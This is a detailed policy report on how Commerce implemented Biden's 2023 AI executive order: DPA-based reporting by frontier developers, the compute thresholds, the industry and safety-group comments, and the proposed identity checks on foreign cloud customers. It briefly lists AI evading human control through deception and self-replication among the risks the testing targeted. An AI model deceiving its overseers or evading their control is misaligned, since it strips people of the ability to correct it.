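# How Gina Raimondo's Commerce Department carried out Biden's 2023 AI order

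## What the order asked of Commerce and the powers it relied on

Gina Raimondo led the US Department of Commerce from March 2021 to January 2025. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI), and assigned her department much of the federal government's work on the most advanced AI models. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

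An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot by itself oblige a private company to do anything, so Biden needed powers that Congress had already granted to make companies hand over information. For Commerce's part of the order, he used two laws. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 for the Korean War, lets the president direct and survey industries that support national defense. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president regulate dealings with foreign persons during a declared emergency. Critics argued that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act well past its purpose.

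Four Commerce agencies had a part in the work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys defense-related industry, handled the compulsory measures. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary technical standards and guidance, and Raimondo set up an AI Safety Institute there to test advanced models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration had to consult the public and report on models that developers let anyone download. The Patent and Trademark Office had the smaller job of explaining how patent law treats inventions made with AI's help.

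### The duties and their deadlines

Biden sent the order to Congress with a covering letter, and both appear in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The compulsory measures are in section 4.2. Under 4.2(a), Raimondo had to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model", meaning roughly a large general-purpose model that could do serious harm. Each company had to report on:

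- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its output), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team testing, in which testers behave as adversaries to find dangerous abilities or flaws, and what the company had done about them.

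NIST was to write the guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any testing they had already done on four subjects: help for non-state actors seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The word "any" limited this duty considerably, because the order did not require companies to test their models. Nothing in 4.2(a) let Commerce delay or forbid a release. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, a group of linked machines able to train a model together, also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

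Sections 4.2(c) and (d) required Raimondo to propose rules for US cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power and storage. Providers would have to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. They would also have to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities and pass on the same kind of report.

| What Commerce had to do | Section | Time allowed | Due | Legal power |
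|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require reports on models and clusters | 4.2(a) | 90 days | 28 January 2024 | Defense Production Act |
| Propose reports on foreign customers' training runs | 4.2(c) | 90 days | 28 January 2024 | IEEPA |
| Propose identity checks by foreign resellers | 4.2(d) | 180 days | 27 April 2024 | IEEPA |
| Issue NIST guidelines on safety and red-team testing | 4.1(a) | 270 days | 26 July 2024 | None needed for voluntary guidance |
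| Report on models with downloadable weights | 4.6 | 270 days | 26 July 2024 | None needed |

Biden told Raimondo to *require* reports from developers within 90 days, but only to *propose* the cloud rules. A proposed rule is a draft for public comment and isn't binding until the agency finalizes it. BIS met the reporting deadline by sending out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024.

Section 4.1 required NIST to extend two of its publications, the AI Risk Management Framework and the Secure Software Development Framework, to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The new companion to the Secure Software Development Framework also had to cover dual-use foundation models. NIST had to start an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, focusing on harmful ones in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to write procedures for red-team tests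 and, with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, help make testing environments available. Other sections added work on screening orders for synthetic DNA and labeling AI-generated content.

### Which models and machines counted

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human-supplied labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery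 of vulnerabilities; and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

That definition is hard to apply to a model that does not yet exist. Section 4.2(b) therefore required Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to keep them up to date. In the meantime, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps in a computer), or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered any computing cluster that was housed in a single data center, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

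A cluster exactly at the order's threshold, running nonstop at its theoretical maximum, would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, and would pass the biological threshold in under 17 minutes. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of that maximum. For the cloud rules, the order combined the two tests, so a foreign customer's model counted only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the size threshold.

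Counting operations is a crude way to measure danger. The threshold would miss a smaller model that was very good at finding software vulnerabilities and cover a very large model that was harmless. As late as September 2024, BIS wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the duty was aimed at models that companies were about to build.

### Where the two powers came from

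Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4555(a)) lets the president obtain information from "any person", require reports and inspect records, by regulation, subpoena or other means, as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. Congress added that the power covers studies of how well American industry could meet the country's defense needs.

Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegated the president's power to survey industry under the Defense Production Act to Commerce, which passed it on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS described this delegation in its proposal for regular reporting, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It already used the power to survey other industries about their production, supply chains, research and finances.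 The Act also keeps the answers confidential unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defense.

IEEPA differs in requiring both an emergency and a foreign party. In his letter to the Speaker of the House, Biden relied on the emergency that President Barack Obama had declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity, rather than declaring a new one. Later orders had extended that emergency, most recently on 19 January 2021. Biden's 2023 order authorized Raimondo to use all the president's IEEPA powers to carry out the cloud measures, which would have imposed duties on American cloud providers concerning their foreign customers and resellers. IEEPA did not suit the case of a US company training its own model on its own machines, so Biden used the Defense Production Act for that.

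### Was AI reporting a matter of defense supply?

Ashley Mehra, then a student at Yale Law School, made the detailed case against that choice in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University that generally favors free markets. Mehra concedes that section 705 is worded broadly but stresses its last condition, that the president may collect information only to enforce or administer the Act, whose purpose is to ensure that critical goods are available for national defense. Past presidents used the Act for physical goods and projects. Truman and Eisenhower expanded production and mining, Ford sped up the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Trump and Biden ordered ventilators and vaccine supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mehra adds that AI was not in short supply and that the order's stated worries about bias, fraud and lost jobs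 had little to do with defense. On this view, Commerce was using a supply law as a pretext to gather information for future regulation.

BIS had argued the opposite four months earlier, in its September 2024 proposal. It said that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to keep up with foreign rivals. BIS argued that the government therefore needed to know how many US companies were building such models or had the hardware to do so, in case it had to stimulate development. The government also needed to know how companies tested the models, since an unreliable one in a weapon could kill people, and how companies secured them, since an enemy might disable or manipulate them. Finally, BIS wanted the results of tests for dangerous abilities because it said the defense industry had to prepare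 for adversaries who would use such models.

The statute's text supports BIS on most of these points. Congress expressly included studies of what industry *can do* for national defense, and such a study does not presuppose a shortage. The Act also defines national defense broadly, to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, which may be "physical or cyber-based". Mehra quotes the sentence on critical infrastructure, but BIS left it out. Mehra's evidence about bias and jobs comes from the order's opening sections on purpose and principles. Section 4.2(a) has its own stated aim, the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI, including for national defense, and none of the items it required companies to report concerned employment or fraud.

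The objection is stronger against the less central parts of the scheme. BIS's argument about use by adversaries connects a biological-weapons test to the defense *industry* only indirectly, and the same reasoning would justify continuous reporting on almost any technology that an army might buy or face. BIS also said the order "mandates" reports on other information about safety, reliability or national security risks, but BIS added that item itself. Such an open-ended demand is harder to defend as an industry study than a question about who owns a model.

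Mehra also suggests that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find powers of vast economic or political significance in general statutory language. That argument looks weak against a reporting requirement, because BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined and thought that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Mehra also accepts that a president could require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the order focused on foreign adversaries. The disagreement is therefore partly about how Biden justified the requirement, not just whether a president can impose one.

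No court seems to have settled the matter. Mehra discusses how judges might rule but cites no lawsuit against section 4.2, and neither does Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota. Rozenshtein returned to the subject when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the Act to make the AI company Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, points out that Biden had used only the information power, which Republicans called overreach, while Hegseth was probably threatening the far stronger power to make companies accept and perform contracts. Biden's use of the Act still made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the law does not cover AI at all.

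### The information power lapsed and came back

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four exempt provisions, and section 705, the information power, is not one of them. Section 705 therefore lapsed with most of the Act after 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026, and in December extended it to 30 September 2026.

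Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, briefly extended the power again, to 11 December 2026. The bill became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. As of 5 December 2026, the power is in force and has six days left. In April, a House committee approved a longer-term renewal, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would also tighten the conditions for compelling companies to put defense contracts first.

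### What the revocation undid

Trump had revoked Biden's order long before that lapse, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The revocation ended the order's instructions to Commerce, so BIS no longer had to collect reports from AI developers and NIST no longer had to carry out the tasks the order had assigned it. It did not repeal either of the laws behind the order.

BIS had proposed requiring quarterly reports but had not finalized the rule when Biden's order was revoked, so companies had no standing duty to file them. The proposal cited the Defense Production Act, Executive Order 13603 and Biden's order as its authority, and the first two remained in force. BIS kept its general power to survey defense-related industry, including AI companies, but lost the instruction to use it on them.

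The cloud measures were also only proposals, and the revocation of Biden's order removed the sections that called for reports on training runs and checks by foreign resellers. It did not cancel the 2015 emergency or the January 2021 order, which were separate acts. NIST's published guidance had never been binding, so companies could still choose whether to use it.

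## Compulsory reports from developers of the largest models

BIS carried out Biden's instruction in two stages. In January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it believed were building the largest models. In September it proposed a permanent rule that would have made such companies report every quarter, but the rule never took effect.

### The January 2024 survey

Raimondo announced the survey at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). She then told Reuters, in an interview that NDTV republished, that companies would get 30 days to answer and that a refusal would be "a red flag for me". Carl Szabo, general counsel of the technology trade group NetChoice, called the order behind the survey "illegal".

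The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the survey on 26 January, so the deadline was about 25 February. In the Federal Register, it described the recipients as companies "identified as developing or planning to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, but did not name them or say how many there were. BIS later called the exercise a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

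BIS does not seem to have published the questionnaire, but in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 member companies, asked for changes to several of its questions. These requests suggest that BIS had asked for scores on standard benchmarks, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, the circumstances in which a company would "pause" development or deployment, and the role of outside evaluators in release decisions. SIIA objected that outside evaluators could not usually judge whether a model was fit to deploy. It also thought BIS should ask whether a company had the right safeguards and focus less on pauses.

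The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (October 2024) reported that companies had complied by telling the department about their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. Commerce gave no names, numbers or findings. Because the Defense Production Act keeps such answers confidential, the public cannot tell whether any test found a dangerous ability or whether officials acted on it.

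### How quarterly reporting would have worked

The rule that BIS proposed on 11 September 2024 applied to "covered U.S. persons". These were US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Universities and nonprofits counted as well as businesses. Any of them would have to notify BIS if they were carrying out either of two activities or planned to do so within six months:

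- a training run using more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster above a set size.

BIS changed the order's definition of a cluster, which had covered only machines in a single data center with network links of over 100 gigabits per second. BIS dropped the single-site condition, so a company could not avoid reporting by spreading its machines over neighboring buildings, but raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude more machines with slower connections. It kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second and specified that companies should calculate this "without sparsity", meaning without counting the speed a chip gains by skipping some of the arithmetic. It also left models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey.

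Notifications would be due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each covering the next six months. The notification would be a short email. BIS would reply with detailed questions, which would start further deadlines. The table gives the dates for a company that, by mid-April, plans a training run for September. BIS set no deadlines for itself, so the dates of its actions are invented.

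| Step | Time allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company notifies BIS of the planned run | By the quarterly date | 15 April |
| Company answers BIS's questions | 30 days | BIS asks on 15 April; answers due 15 May |
| Company corrects an incomplete answer | 14 days | BIS objects on 20 May; correction due 3 June |
| Company clarifies its answers | 7 days, with extensions on request | BIS asks on 10 June; reply due 17 June |

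The company would have to report the September run in its April notification, which would cover everything planned up to 15 October, and again in its July notification, which would cover plans up to 15 January. If the company made its plan in May, the July notification would be the first to include the run.

BIS's questions had to address the order's three topics (training, model weights and red-team results) and the open-ended one that BIS had added. Companies that had answered the January survey would only have to report what had changed since. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that each quarter, and could stop after seven confirmations in a row.

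A cluster would need about 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, to reach BIS's threshold of 10^20. Chips spend much of a real training run waiting for data. If they achieved 40% of their theoretical maximum, or 4 × 10^19 operations per second, they would pass the reporting threshold for models, 10^26 operations, in 2.5 million seconds, about 29 days. Half as many chips would fall below the cluster threshold but could still complete a reportable training run in about 58 days. A company that rented the smaller cluster for such a run would therefore have to report its model, even though the owner would not have to report the cluster.

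BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The range is strangely wide, given that BIS had surveyed the likely candidates eight months earlier. BIS may have been cautious about confidential answers, or unsure who would qualify. It expected the number to grow as the technology advanced, although Commerce could limit the growth by revising the thresholds.

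### Industry's complaints about work, secrecy and scope

BIS took comments until 11 October 2024 under docket BIS-2024-0047. The main trade groups accepted that the government could ask for reports but disputed how often and how much companies should have to report. BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies, which is about 83 hours a quarter. CCIA, a technology trade group, wrote in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that this figure "vastly underestimates" the work. CCIA wanted reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer follow-up questions. SIIA also preferred one or two reports a year.

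The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked for annual reports only. It said reporting would take staff time because a company would have to bring together the people who run its computing infrastructure, build its models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing, along with the lawyers who advise them.

These groups knew their members' work better than BIS did, and the estimate may well have been too low, but none offered a figure of its own. Even if the true figure was ten times higher, each company would have needed fewer than two full-time employees for the job, a trivial expense compared with a cluster of 100,000 chips. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from an advocacy group that favored regulation, made the same comparison and supported quarterly reports. SIIA's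 worry about start-ups applies more to the future, since a fixed threshold covers smaller companies as computing gets cheaper.

Industry had a stronger case about secrecy. A notification could reveal a company's plans for its next model six months ahead, and the answers that followed would describe how it guarded the model's weights. BIS proposed to receive the notifications by ordinary email. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately is little help if an intruder can read the inbox. CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber also wanted BIS to state that the reports would be exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public ask for government records.

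Safety groups shared the concern about email. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, recommended end-to-end encryption and strict access controls in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). BIS could have adopted either suggestion without weakening the rule.

The complaints about vagueness were also justified. CCIA and the Chamber asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster that it had already disclosed and was still using. The proposed text referred to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which suggests not, but BIS never said so directly. CCIA also found the meaning of "training run" unclear. BIS had defined it as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including later fine-tuning. This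 definition did not make clear whether a company that used 8 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning had to add the two together and report.

### What safety groups wanted added

AI safety advocates generally supported the rule but thought it asked for too little. Their most serious concern was that BIS would have required companies to report the results of "relevant" red-team tests but still let them decide what to test, how thoroughly to test it and whom to employ as testers.

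METR noticed that BIS had also left the order's list of four test subjects, among them biological weapons and self-replication, out of the binding text and repeated it only in its explanation of the rule. METR asked BIS to restore the list and to tie reporting to NIST's draft guidance on misuse. It also listed specific measures that BIS could request, such as scores on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and "uplift" studies, which compare how well people plan a biological attack with and without a model's help. These changes would have made companies' results easier to compare, but companies still would not have had to run the tests, because METR's wording covered only testing "that the company has conducted".

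The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, focused on how a company might present its results. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) argued that averages can hide a rare but catastrophic failure and that testers may have a financial stake in the model's success. Chaudhry therefore wanted BIS to collect raw data, including outliers, and anonymized profiles of the testers that disclosed their expertise and conflicts of interest. This would have given officials a way to judge a reassuring result, but it would also have required the much larger and more sensitive data collection that industry feared.

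Several groups also thought that a quarter was too long to wait. The youth advocacy group Encode Justice, in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team only nine days to test a new model before release. Under the proposed schedule, the group said, BIS might not have heard of such an episode for two and a half months. The delay could be even longer, since a company that decided on 16 July to start a 29-day training run could finish it in August and release the model in September, before its next notification on 15 October.

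Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to ask questions outside the schedule, around large training runs and in the two weeks before a release. Chaudhry proposed one week's notice of unforeseen dangerous capabilities, and Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies such capabilities, proposed five days. Palisade also suggested that BIS interview companies' employees every quarter and let them report anonymously if their employer misled the government. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a similar channel for staff and outsiders in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. The proposals for employee reports are especially important because BIS otherwise had no obvious way to learn that a company had left something out.

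The rule would not have let BIS stop a release. The Center for AI Policy wrote that reporting was "no guarantee that companies will act responsibly", because competition might still push them to release models without enough testing. It wanted Congress to authorize the reports explicitly, and it argued that only required safety measures or clearer legal liability would change companies' incentives. The center described the rule's limits fairly, but BIS could hardly have gone further under a power to collect information.

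### Is computing power the right trigger?

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes the use of data and technology, criticized the threshold of 10^26 operations itself. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that a model trained with less computing power could perform better and pose more danger than a larger one, citing *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere. The think tank wanted BIS to base the reporting requirement on performance, in line with draft guidance from NIST's AI Safety Institute, which recommended judging risk by a model's capabilities.

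This proposal would be difficult to apply because BIS wanted to hear about training runs up to six months before they began, when there was no model to test. A company can estimate the number of operations in advance from its chips and its schedule, but it can only guess at the finished model's abilities. If performance decided who had to report, a company could also escape the duty by having its model do badly on tests. Operations are easier to check than abilities, although CCIA and SIIA both pointed out that companies counted them in different ways. The two groups asked BIS to follow a method from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. BIS had settled one common discrepancy by specifying that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations.

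Supporters of the threshold acknowledged its limits. The Center for AI Policy backed it as an "interim and evolving" measure. Encode Justice called it probably the best proxy for risk then available, but warned that within five years developers might match the best models of 2024 with a fraction of the operations. It asked BIS to review the thresholds twice a year. It also found a flaw in the order's lower threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological data. If biological data makes up 60% of one model's training set and 40% of another's, and the second set is twice as large, the second model has learned from a third more biological data but might not be subject to the lower threshold.

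For a reporting duty, the case for counting operations seems stronger. If the threshold covers a harmless model, its developer spends some hours on paperwork. Missing a dangerous model that falls below the threshold is more worrying. Regular revision would only partly solve that problem, because officials would need to know about the smaller model before they could revise the number. A second trigger based on test results could have identified some of these models after training. The think tank was also concerned that volunteers on open-source projects could not say who "owned" a model, but this mattered less because few informal groups could assemble the computing power to reach 10^26 operations.

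### What replaced the rule

BIS never finalized the proposal. Trump revoked the order just over three months after the comment period ended. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still lists the rule as proposed, and BIS does not appear to have formally withdrawn it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold, applying to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, uses it too. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, which addresses the delay that had worried critics of BIS's quarterly schedule.

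On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers may decline. Officials would choose the models through classified tests of their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is closer to the performance-based trigger that the Center for Data Innovation had wanted. An analysis in Just Security, a legal journal, noted that Trump had invoked no statute that could support a compulsory review, whereas Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act.

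It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only".

Commerce had already used export controls to restrict access to a developer's models, which the reporting rule would not have allowed. On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor as secretary, sent a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Hsiao (2026), *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*. The department directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline to comply, according to ABC News' *Anthropic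 says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns, according to Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The legal basis for this was also uncertain. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called the export regulations a strained fit. Commerce could in principle have placed the models in a category of controlled goods, but in May 2025 Trump's BIS had rescinded the Biden-era rule that was to create one for model weights.

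## Proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers

On 29 January 2024, three days after sending its survey to AI developers, BIS proposed a rule for US cloud providers with foreign customers. Providers normally asked new customers for an email address and a means of payment, but had no general duty to establish who they were. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) described how foreign hackers exploited this by renting American servers to steal trade secrets, spy or attack critical infrastructure, then moving to new servers before investigators could trace them. Some rented through foreign resellers, which buy computing power from US providers and rent it out. If a reseller kept no record of its customers, investigators could not identify them by serving the reseller with a legal demand.

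The proposal combined instructions from two presidents. Trump had signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers and a procedure for cutting off those who used American servers for cyberattacks. Commerce asked for public comments that September and received 21, but it had not proposed a rule when Biden signed his own order in October 2023. Sections 4.2(c) and (d) of Biden's order added requirements for reports on foreign customers' AI training and identity checks by foreign resellers. BIS put the requirements of both orders into one draft rule, which was mostly about ordinary cloud accounts but included a measure on AI in section 7.308.

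### The identity checks

The rule would have covered any US person or company offering "infrastructure as a service", meaning processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. It would also have covered free trials and US companies that resell another provider's service.

Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program suited to its size and risks. Before opening an account, it had to determine whether the customer and the customer's owners were US persons, a term that, as in the reporting rule, included anyone located in the United States. If they all were, the rule required nothing more. From a foreign customer, the provider had to collect:

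- a name, an address and the place from which the customer would use the service;
- a card number, account number, cryptocurrency wallet or other source of payment;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet (IP) addresses from which the customer reached the account, with the date and time of each visit.

A company would also have to name its beneficial owners, the individuals who owned at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control over it. If five people each owned a fifth of a company, the provider would have to identify only those with substantial control. BIS was still seeking comments on the phrase "substantial control."

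The provider would then have to verify these identities until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. BIS did not prescribe particular documents, and it decided against requiring national identity numbers because it thought this would be unduly burdensome. A provider that could not verify a customer would follow its own written terms for refusing, limiting or closing the account. Providers would have to keep their records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account, so that investigators could still ask for them.

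Every year, the provider would have to certify to BIS that it had updated its program, list its foreign resellers and state how many foreign customers it had failed to verify. Each foreign reseller would need an equivalent program. The US provider would have to send BIS a copy of the reseller's program within ten days of a request, and would have 30 days to drop any reseller that did not correct its failings. Civil fines could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Willful violators would face up to 20 years in prison.

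A provider could avoid the identity checks by running an approved anti-abuse program. The provider would have to look for and act on warning signs, such as suspicious identity papers or unusual account activity. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider helped law enforcement and had joined an industry consortium for sharing data on threats. In a letter for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Voci (2024) preferred this exemption over identity checks but asked for clear criteria, a timeline and a right of appeal, because a company might otherwise have to build both an identity-check program and an anti-abuse program while it waited for a decision. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, began studying how the exemptions and the consortium could work.

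The Secretary could also prohibit or set conditions on accounts belonging to a particular foreign person, or to anyone in a particular country, if there were reasonable grounds to link them to attacks launched from American servers. A restriction would last up to a year unless the Secretary extended it. The draft gave providers 180 days to comply, although BIS's explanation of it mentioned 30. Either period would be too long to interrupt an attack, so this power was better suited to persistent offenders.

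### How BIS would learn of a foreign training run

Section 7.308 required a report whenever a provider had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Awareness of a high probability counted as knowledge, and BIS could infer knowledge from evidence that a provider had deliberately ignored the facts. In one of BIS's examples, an American company that invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits must report the deal if it has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model.

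BIS defined these models as ones that could help with tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities or spreading disinformation, and that either met the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or had other "technical parameters of concern". It left the technical conditions to later notices. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a privacy group, objected that almost any model that generates text or images could help spread disinformation. A numerical threshold would have solved most of this problem. Biden's order had set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations on a large cluster. BIS left it out of the draft and had not issued its own when comments closed on 29 April 2024.

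Suppose a Brazilian company wants to rent American chips through a reseller in Singapore. Its founder owns 60% of it, an investor owns 30% and employees share the rest. Before opening the account, the reseller would collect the company's details and verify the identities of the company, the founder and the investor. By 1 March, BIS has adopted the order's threshold, and on that day the company signs a contract for a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, starting on 1 April.

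The reseller would have 15 days, until 16 March, to report the contract to the US provider. The provider would have to pass the report to BIS within 30 days of the contract, by 31 March. If BIS asked further questions on 10 April, the answers would be due on 25 April. The report would identify the company and its owners and give the expected number of operations, the start and end dates and the type of chip. It would also describe how the company protected its model's weights and any unauthorized access to them in the past four years. If the reseller refused to report, the US provider would have to suspend its service.

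BIS might therefore learn of the run only a day before it began. If the company had started training on the day it signed, a 29-day run could have finished before the report arrived. Either way, Section 7.308 did not let BIS stop the run.

Voci objected that cloud providers have no direct access to much of this information, such as how a customer trains its models or guards against intruders. The Chamber wanted a report only when a foreign customer used a set amount of computing, such as 10^26 operations, on export-controlled chips within a limited period, such as three months. The time limit would exclude customers who passed the threshold through long ordinary use, but it would also let a developer avoid a report by training a model more slowly. At 3 × 10^25 operations a month, a four-month run would total 1.2 × 10^26 operations but only 9 × 10^25 in any three months.

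### What compliance would have cost

BIS estimated that the whole rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies the rule would affect. It counted about 25 main providers for the low estimate. For the high one it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country, although it thought most did not resell cloud services. It left out the costs to foreign resellers and said it lacked the data to put a precise dollar value on the benefits.

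BIS also assumed that identifying a customer, verifying the details and keeping the records would take an employee 20 minutes on average. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, put BIS's figure at $39 per check and contrasted it with a 2022 survey of banks, where each customer review had cost $500 to $4,500 and taken 31 to 210 days. The survey figures probably overstate the cost for cloud providers, since BIS let them choose simpler methods for less risky accounts. But 20 minutes seems short for checking the owners of a foreign company from documents in another language.

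BIS never published a reply to the 2024 comments because it never finalized the rule, but it had already answered similar objections from 2021. On cost, it said providers could fit their programs to their size and risks, and US resellers could adopt their supplier's program. It expected to give companies a year to comply. It refused to give small companies a blanket exemption, because attackers could use a small provider too. The i2Coalition still joined other trade associations in a letter asking Raimondo to reconsider.

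### Would hackers have given their real names?

Critics also doubted that the checks would work. In September 2023, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security had concluded that identity checks of this kind were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, explained that hackers could evade the checks with stolen payment details, shell companies or verified accounts bought on the black market. It cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used valid accounts to stay inside some victims' networks for at least five years.

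BIS had heard in 2021 that skilled hackers would get around the checks, and it did not rebut the point directly. Its proposal required providers to update their programs every year as threats changed. BIS also wanted the records for investigations after an attack, where a false name with a real payment trail or IP address might still help. The checks would probably have worked better against careless criminals and negligent resellers than against foreign intelligence services.

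Checking only foreigners would also be difficult. ITIF argued that providers would have to make Americans prove their status, since a foreign customer could otherwise claim to be American. The Center for Democracy & Technology expected providers to demand passports or green cards, because foreign visitors can also get driver's licenses. The rule weakens that argument by counting visitors as US persons while they are in the country. But customers can easily disguise their location online, so providers would still have had reason to ask Americans for documents. BIS answered that providers would need only "reasonable due diligence" to test a customer's claim to be a US person, and it asked the public whether the required data would be enough.

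### Privacy and foreign competitors

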